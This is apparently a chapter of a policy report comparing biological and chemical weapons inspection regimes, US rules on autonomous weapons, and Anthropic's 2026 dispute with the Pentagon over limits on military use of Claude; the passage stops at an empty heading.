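In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created inspections. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text with three main parts:

- States would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme.
- Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, and others to clear up questions about a declaration.
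- Members could request an investigation of a suspected violation, which would need a vote to go ahead.

American drug makers accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed the routine visits, which they thought would endanger their trade secrets and reputations for too little benefit. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues recorded the disagreement in August 2000 in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint article by industry representatives and arms control scientists.

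Drug makers had good reason to worry about their secrets. Roger Majak, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that a chemical company's secret is often a single catalyst or production technique, which it can fairly easily withhold from inspectors, but a biotechnology company's secret may be the organism itself, and anyone who takes a sample can grow more (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). He added that inspectors cannot compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, because microbes multiply, and that a modern plant can sterilise itself within hours. Drug makers also remembered a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, which the State Department had handled badly.

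The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, its chief negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random list. He thought even the most intrusive visits would not give reliable information, and that they would put trade secrets and American defensive research at risk.

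A comparison with chemical inspections shows the force of his point about numbers. In 1997 American officials expected inspectors to visit about 40 private chemical plants a year, out of some 200 that were open to inspection. If inspectors chose at random, a plant's chance of at least one visit in five years would be

1 − (1 − 40/200)⁵ ≈ 67%.

If inspectors spread the same 40 visits over 10,000 biological sites, the chance would fall to

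1 − (1 − 40/10,000)⁵ ≈ 2%.

Nor would every visit to a guilty plant reveal anything.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led the arms control scientists' side of the joint article, thought this argument missed the purpose of the protocol. *Allergic Reaction* (Rosenberg, 2001) cites a former CIA official's view that a government making germ weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant. If it had to declare that plant, it would move the work to a secret site rather than risk a visit, at greater cost and with a harder time explaining the site if anyone found it. On this view, random visits can be useful even if they never catch anyone. Rosenberg also blamed the United States for some of the weaknesses it complained about. American negotiators had insisted on exemptions for defensive laboratories, opposed declarations from most production plants and obtained a ban on taking samples during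 visits.

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. The evidence mostly supports him. European drug companies, some of them branches of the same multinationals, had helped their governments support the protocol, so the difference probably lay with the governments. Rosenberg thought that American officials had encouraged the industry's complaints and hidden their own concerns behind them. Those concerns included secret defensive work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

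The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Some delegations, for example, wanted to end Western export controls on dangerous germs and equipment.

Drug makers' objections therefore helped weaken the protocol, but they do not seem to have been the main reason it failed. The industry was also willing to look for a workable form of inspection. Over a dozen of its senior scientists and managers later helped CSIS, a Washington think tank, plan trial inspections of drug plants.

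### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends the inspectors. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

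| Schedule | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close ingredients with almost no civilian use | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, a gas of the First World War now used to make plastics |

Companies first declare what they make. The Commerce Department expected reports from about 2,000 American sites, according to the U.S. Senate hearing transcript *Chemical Weapons Convention*. More than 90% of these sites made only unlisted organic chemicals and had to fill in a three-page form giving their location and rough level of production.

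Inspectors then make routine visits to some of the declared plants to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Under what negotiators call "managed access", a company can cover sensitive equipment or withhold documents, but the host government must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. The biological protocol would have given members a weaker power, since an investigation would have needed a vote to begin.

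Early inspections went better than critics had feared. Congressional auditors spoke to the first seven American companies inspected, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. The companies that reported costs gave figures from about $6,000 to $107,000, compared with a government estimate of $54,000 for a typical inspection.

### Why the chemical industry supported inspection

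The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied hard for the US Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Its board, which included executives from Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and dozens of other companies, signed a letter urging senators to vote yes. Fred Webber, the association's president, testified that the industry did not make chemical weapons but did make products that others could turn into them.

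The industry also had a commercial reason to support the convention. Members would have to restrict trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stayed outside. According to the White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, manufacturers thought this could put $600 million a year in sales at risk. That was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but far more than the cost of inspections, which would be about $2.2 million for forty visits a year at $54,000 each.

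The chemical makers had also spent almost 20 years helping to shape the rules. Webber called the protection of confidential information their top priority and said they had tested the procedures repeatedly in real plants. Two chemical companies had already shown that they put little value on weapons business when they refused in 1990 to sell the US Army an ingredient it needed for new nerve-gas shells.

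Some companies disagreed. Kevin Kearns, who spoke for a group of mostly family-owned firms, said they already struggled with red tape and, unlike large companies, could not afford lobbyists. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, argued that large companies often tolerate regulation because it makes business harder for small competitors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the manufacturers hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, a claim Webber angrily denied. Kathleen Bailey, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a trial inspection in which samples taken outside a rocket-fuel plant had revealed classified information.

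The U.S. Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis, which made American plants harder to check.

The drug industry's trade association supported the chemical treaty too, so it did not object to inspection in principle. Its position changed when the circumstances did:

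| | Chemical treaty, 1997 | Biological protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector might learn | Usually a process that the company can cover up | Possibly the makeup of a valuable organism |
| Cost to industry if the US stayed out | About $600 million a year in sales | No comparable trade penalty |
| Position of the industry most affected | For routine inspections | Against routine visits |

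An industry may support a rule when weapons bring it little or no income and it would lose customers by staying outside. It must also be able to show inspectors what they need to see without giving away its most valuable property. AI companies with mostly civilian customers would meet the first condition, but they might not meet the second, because anyone who copies a trained model, like anyone who takes a sample of a bacterial strain, has the whole thing.

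### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden weapons

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons at a plant in Kentucky. It was the last of eight declared possessors to finish, and by then the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (2023). Both countries missed the original ten-year deadline.

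The declared stocks did not include all the weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and handed them over. OPCW investigators later found that Syrian government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine, including in an attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. Bernard Baruch had feared that a veto would protect violators of an atomic treaty in much the same way.

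Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The United States has since accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine. In 2023 President Biden called on Russia and Syria to admit to undeclared programmes, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023).

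Challenge inspections exist for cases like these, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. If a government requests one and the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish and may face a request for an inspection in return.

### How far inspection explains the difference

The Soviet Union built the world's largest germ-weapons programme under the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors. Russia destroyed the world's largest declared stock of chemical weapons under a ban that provided for inspection. The two bans also differed in several other ways, so the contrast is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems.

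One is military value, though its effect is mixed. If low value were enough to make a ban work, the biological ban should have been easier to keep than the chemical one. Nixon thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but Soviet leaders, who also had one, spent heavily on them. States with similar forces can therefore value the same weapon differently, and scientists like Ovchinnikov can raise its perceived value.

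The United States had also decided to give up both kinds of weapon before a treaty required it to. Congress ordered the destruction of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, as Amy Smithson pointed out in a 1997 study of the Senate debate published with Michael Krepon. The Pentagon also supported the chemical treaty. Inspection can't have caused those decisions, though it assured Americans that Russia was destroying its weapons too.

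Russia offers a closer comparison because it had to deal with both kinds of weapon. In the 1990s it kept British and American visitors out of suspicious biological sites, and by 1996 those visits had stopped. Between 2002 and 2017 it destroyed its declared chemical weapons under inspection. The two cases also differed in ways other than inspection. The chemical destruction began years later, under a different president. Western governments helped pay for the destruction plants, and thousands of tonnes of ageing nerve agent endangered people living nearby.

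Governments also agree to inspections more readily where inspectors have a fair chance of finding something. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses, and making its ingredients requires plants that can withstand corrosive materials, whereas a laboratory can destroy a germ culture in an afternoon and grow another within days from a frozen vial. The chemical ban therefore succeeded partly because chemical weapons are harder to hide, and the same inspections at biological plants would probably have achieved less.

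The two cases better support the narrower conclusion that inspection gave states confidence to destroy the chemical weapons they had declared, but did not stop a government determined to keep or make others in secret. The biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, gave states no such confidence, and the Soviet military and its scientists could hide an entire industry from the other members for 14 years after the ban took effect.

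## National rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, whose software is even easier to hide than a germ culture. Governments wrote most of the existing rules for their own forces. One of the most detailed is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive binds everyone who designs, buys, tests or uses weapons for the US Defense Department. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection.

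The directive requires weapons of both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An officer could therefore exercise the required judgment before launch without approving any of the strikes that follow. Supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control", which usually means that someone can still understand, decide on and stop the use of force.

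The directive sets conditions for building autonomous weapons but bans none, and the department can rewrite those conditions without asking Congress. It did so in January 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, called the revision its first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. The experts it interviewed welcomed the change from a vague process to one that officials could follow. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Both views may be right, because an armed service that did not know how to get approval had a reason to avoid these weapons.

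### One attack drone, step by step

Suppose that the US Army wants a small attack drone to search a square ten kilometres on each side. Its software looks for one model of enemy tank, and it dives on any it finds without asking anyone. Whether senior officials must review it depends on details of its use:

| What the drone does | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Finds tanks and reports them, but carries no weapon | Outside the directive | No |
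| Homes in on one tank that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks any tank of that model in the square | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Does the same while an operator watches and can call it off | Autonomous, with supervision | Yes, twice |
| Defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack, under supervision | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Disables equipment without physical force or lethal effect | Exempt | No |

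The exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment. A drone that targeted people would need both reviews, though the directive would not forbid it. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

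The same drone could home in on one chosen tank or search for any tank of that model, depending on a software setting. The directive separates these two cases by intended use, so it has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Commanders are not allowed to switch a weapon to an unapproved use, but an outsider could not tell from examining the aircraft whether they had.

The tank-hunting drone needs its first approval before "formal development". For a small programme, that stage begins after a preliminary design review, so a company can build and fly early prototypes without the senior reviewers' approval. The drone needs approval again before fielding, which means making it available for operations and includes using a prototype in combat.

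| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and staff can reprogram it quickly |
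| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The drone would not pass the first review if it kept searching until its battery ran out, wherever the wind carried it. It must be designed to attack only within the time and area the commander intends, and to break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. Adding a boundary and a timer would fix this.

Testing is a harder obstacle. The directive calls for tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and for a search for unexpected behaviour. An invented example shows why realism matters. The drone attacks 99% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 1% of trucks for tanks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it attacks 99 tanks and one truck, so 99% of its attacks are correct. In a district with 100 tanks and 9,900 trucks, the same software attacks

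0.99 × 100 = 99 tanks and 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 trucks.

Half of the drone's attacks are now mistakes, although its software is no worse. Officials who saw only the results from the test range might approve it.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean never attacking. The three reviewers decide what is acceptable. They could reject the drone for crowded districts and approve it for a desert front. To use it later somewhere very different, or against other targets, the army would need both approvals again.

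The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the senior reviews for the drone in a case of "urgent military need", another undefined phrase, if any of the officials who conduct them requested it. The drone would still have to undergo testing and a legal review, but three senior officials would no longer have to agree that the results are good enough.

### What outsiders know about reviews and waivers

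The public knows very little about how the Pentagon has applied the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that in 2019, seven years after the senior review process began, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

An absence of known reviews could mean that the rule worked by deterrence, like the sanctions Miller studied, and led the services to choose semi-autonomous designs. But it could also mean that the services described their weapons in ways that avoided review, or that reviews were secret. The armed service that wants a weapon decides whether to submit it for review, and the working group advises on that question when asked. The department's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record whenever a weapon falls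 under an exemption, but the public does not see those records.

Congress has asked for more information in three successive defence policy acts, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- Since the act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
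- The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. These reporting duties made it harder for the Pentagon to abandon the review quietly, but they did not change the standard a weapon must meet. The information goes to committees whose members also decide where weapons money is spent.

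### The AI strategy and the new command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 pushed in the other direction. It stated that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy can affect how officials apply Directive 3000.09 without amending it, because reviewers who must decide whether a risk is "acceptable" now know that the secretary considers delay the greater risk.

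The push to build drones began before Hegseth. Seven months after signing the 2023 directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the summer of 2026 the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a task force led by the Army. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis site, took this as a sign that the department was still working out how to organise the effort.

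On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He compared cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army beat armoured French knights at Agincourt in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November:

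| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Owen West and Max Strasiser added in the memo that, without legislation, the secretary could delegate his existing powers. Money is another obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up funds depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

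Drone makers would gain from a headquarters whose approved mission includes working with industry to build uncrewed weapons rapidly. So would officers whose promotions would come to depend on drones, much as Air Force careers once depended on missiles. But the command could have been created without pressure from either group. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had shown what cheap drones could do, and Hegseth blamed the Pentagon's structure for adopting them too slowly. If Ferguson is right that the established services and contractors still prefer crewed ships and aircraft, the command is partly a way to bypass them. Fear and recent combat explain its creation better than industrial pressure does. Once it exists, the people who run it will have their own reasons to ask for more drones, even if the threat recedes.

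Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems for performance, security and compliance with ethical principles, but the first assessments are not due until January 2028, three months after the command should begin work. The order excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include some of the most powerful ones.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Several senators tried to turn parts of the directive into law in June 2026. Mark Kelly proposed requirements for human judgment in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), and Adam Schiff proposed design and safety rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a third bill, from Jack Reed and Chris Coons. All four senators are Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the language, according to the Arms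 Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The text that the committee approved on 10 June would write the senior reviews into law. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then spells out what a weapon needs:

- supervision by operators, who receive enough data to monitor it;
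- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate clause deals with the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

These rules would be harder to escape than the directive, because a defence secretary cannot rewrite a statute. They would still allow the imagined tank-hunting drone. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

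The requirement that an operator be able to intervene could conflict with one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is that a drone can keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio. If supervision has to last until the strike, the drone would have to break off whenever it lost contact, and would lose much of its value. The committee's wording leaves room to argue that a stop button is enough even if it works only while the radio does, but under that reading the rule would change little.

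Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had asked for a firmer line around the decision to take a human life. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the group warned that without a law, contractors, technology companies and officials would set the rules. It also did not want people "rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations". Directive 3000.09 does little about that problem, because software that only recommends targets is not itself a weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House draft addressed the problem by telling the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that helps plan attacks, develop targets or recommend strikes.

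The same Senate draft also promoted the weapons it regulated by allowing for a robotics command under a four-star officer, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. This was more than three months before Hegseth announced such a command. The House committee's draft had no such provision. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

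Negotiators then wrote a 4,110-page compromise, which House Republicans had published by 9 December, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'nin 2027 savunma bütçesi tasarısının son halinde İsrail ile işbirliği maddesi yer* (2026). The most widely reported cut removed measures to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely. Zengerle's *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (2026) had reported this cut the day before.

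The compromise text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains measures that would help the military adopt autonomous systems. Its opening titles cover standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, places to test small drones and a plan for reconnaissance units built around them. The text dated 8 December had no bill number yet. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law. The Senate committee's rules on human judgment will have legal force only if the final act includes them.

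### Europe's exemption and other states' policies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broad and binding, but Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies to private companies as well as armed forces. The Act still covers the civilian use of a system that also has military uses, and it covers a military system if the police later adopt it.

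Member states wanted the exemption because they regard defence as a national responsibility. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member, and the Act's preamble says international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. The European Commission's first draft excluded military systems in April 2021, so the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cannot have caused the exemption. Member states later widened it to cover national security. European arms makers benefit because they avoid the Act's paperwork and fines, but protecting their own powers gave governments reason enough to ask for it. The European Parliament called in 2018 for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control over attacks, but it has no authority over national armies.

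China has set out its views mainly in papers for diplomats. In 2021 it urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In a paper the next year, it described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a drone with an off switch would be acceptable, as would almost any weapon an army would want to buy.

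In 2022 Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for weapons with AI that keeps humans responsible for their use. Russian diplomats have argued that each state should choose its own form of human control. Israel has told other governments that the existing law of war is sufficient, and says its analysts must independently check the targets its software suggests. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person a system called Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the officers were right, people can follow a rule requiring human approval of every strike while using very little judgment.

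According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, all three states were investing heavily in autonomous weapons in 2023 and resisting a treaty, as were the United States and several of its allies. None of the three has published a review procedure as detailed as the American one. Their armies may have such a procedure, but it cannot reassure rivals who have not seen it.

### Whether soldiers will insist on reliable weapons

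Supporters of internal rules have a good reply to the objection that the Pentagon is judging its own weapons. Soldiers do not want a weapon that attacks the wrong targets, because it may attack them. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon science panel later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. An armed service that has lost pilots this way may test the next system more strictly than an outside inspector would. It also knows far more about the weapon and can act without a rival country's agreement.

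This argument is strongest where a failure hurts the army that caused it. Soldiers have less to lose when a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a tank, although many would be horrified and the law of war requires them to take care. The Patriot case is also a reason not to rely on the directive's senior reviews, because a supervised weapon that defends troops against incoming missiles would be exempt from them. In wartime, commanders trying to win may sensibly prefer a drone that works fairly well now to one that works very well in two years, and the waiver exists for that situation.

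Getting reliable weapons also depends on identifying unreliable ones. The Pentagon's test office evaluates weapons independently of the programmes that build them, and the Senate committee wants it to check that autonomous weapons work as expected. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

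## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

Governments wrote all the rules described so far, including the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. In early 2026, a supplier, Anthropic, set its own limits by refusing to let the US armed forces use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by barring Claude from its supply chain.

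### Google and Project Maven

Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon AI programme after an earlier dispute. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 and aimed to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the AI. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

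The Pentagon kept the programme and hired other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed Maven into a targeting system that American forces now use widely. In February 2025 Google dropped its weapons pledge, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. By that summer the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, and the first model on it was Google's.

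A company's pledge is even weaker than a guideline between states because the company can drop it without consulting anyone. In 2018, Google's engineers made the company's pledge effective, probably because Google could replace the Pentagon's money more easily than it could replace the engineers.

### Anthropic's two limits

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the later dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

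Anthropic had no way to enforce these limits. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users ask or switch the model off. Canada had similarly little ability to enforce limits on how India used the research reactor it supplied.

In the autumn of 2025, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. For example, a government can buy records of people's movements, but until recently it had too few analysts to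 turn them into a profile of everyone.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. His AI strategy instructed officials to include "any lawful use" language in each one.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

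### The breakdown of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a government would not usually force a supplier it considers a sabotage risk to keep supplying it.

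Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but bar it from letting them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The models run only on cloud servers, with OpenAI's own safety software and access for its security-cleared engineers. In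 early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

The weapons clause adds little to what the Pentagon's rules already forbid. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause would probably allow a drone that attacks any tank of a particular model. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen them later, but those rules were already loose. The restriction to cloud servers may matter more, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use an AI model in a data centre.

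Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. The two companies had similar worries about the same two uses, but OpenAI accepted the government's law and policy as the standard, while Anthropic wanted its own terms to apply.

### Two designations under two laws

On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, which rested on two laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so the company had to sue twice.

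| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it guards against | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, theft of data or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
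| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic's disputed Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of punitive measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, at least ten times the contract's maximum value, because so many of its customers also work for the government.

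### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not Amodei. Contractual limits also leave some cases unclear, and someone has to decide whether a particular operation counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If he described the offer correctly, commanders could not rely on it when planning operations.

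Joel Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the docket of the Washington case. In a statement for the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to letting a supplier that the armed forces depend on keep control over lawful military uses, because this leaves the forces unsure what they can rely on.

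Yet the Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have done little to restrict the Pentagon, though the Pentagon could reply that the next supplier might object to a use it did need.

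Anthropic's first argument concerns reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's view that AI is not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons. The imagined tank-hunting drone was right in 99% of its attacks on a test range but in only half of them among ordinary traffic. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer where such a drop will occur. It can refuse to certify its product for a particular use, as an engine maker might for some manoeuvre, without taking over military command.

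This argument makes a stronger case for letting Anthropic warn the Pentagon than for letting it veto the Pentagon's decisions. The Pentagon also tests weapons, and it could hear Amodei's advice and overrule it. But Anthropic did not insist on remaining the supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

The company's other argument is that if the government can punish a supplier for refusing a contract term by excluding it from defence work, every contractor has to weigh that risk before it objects to anything. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from technology trade associations, former service secretaries and 149 former judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same work.

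### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

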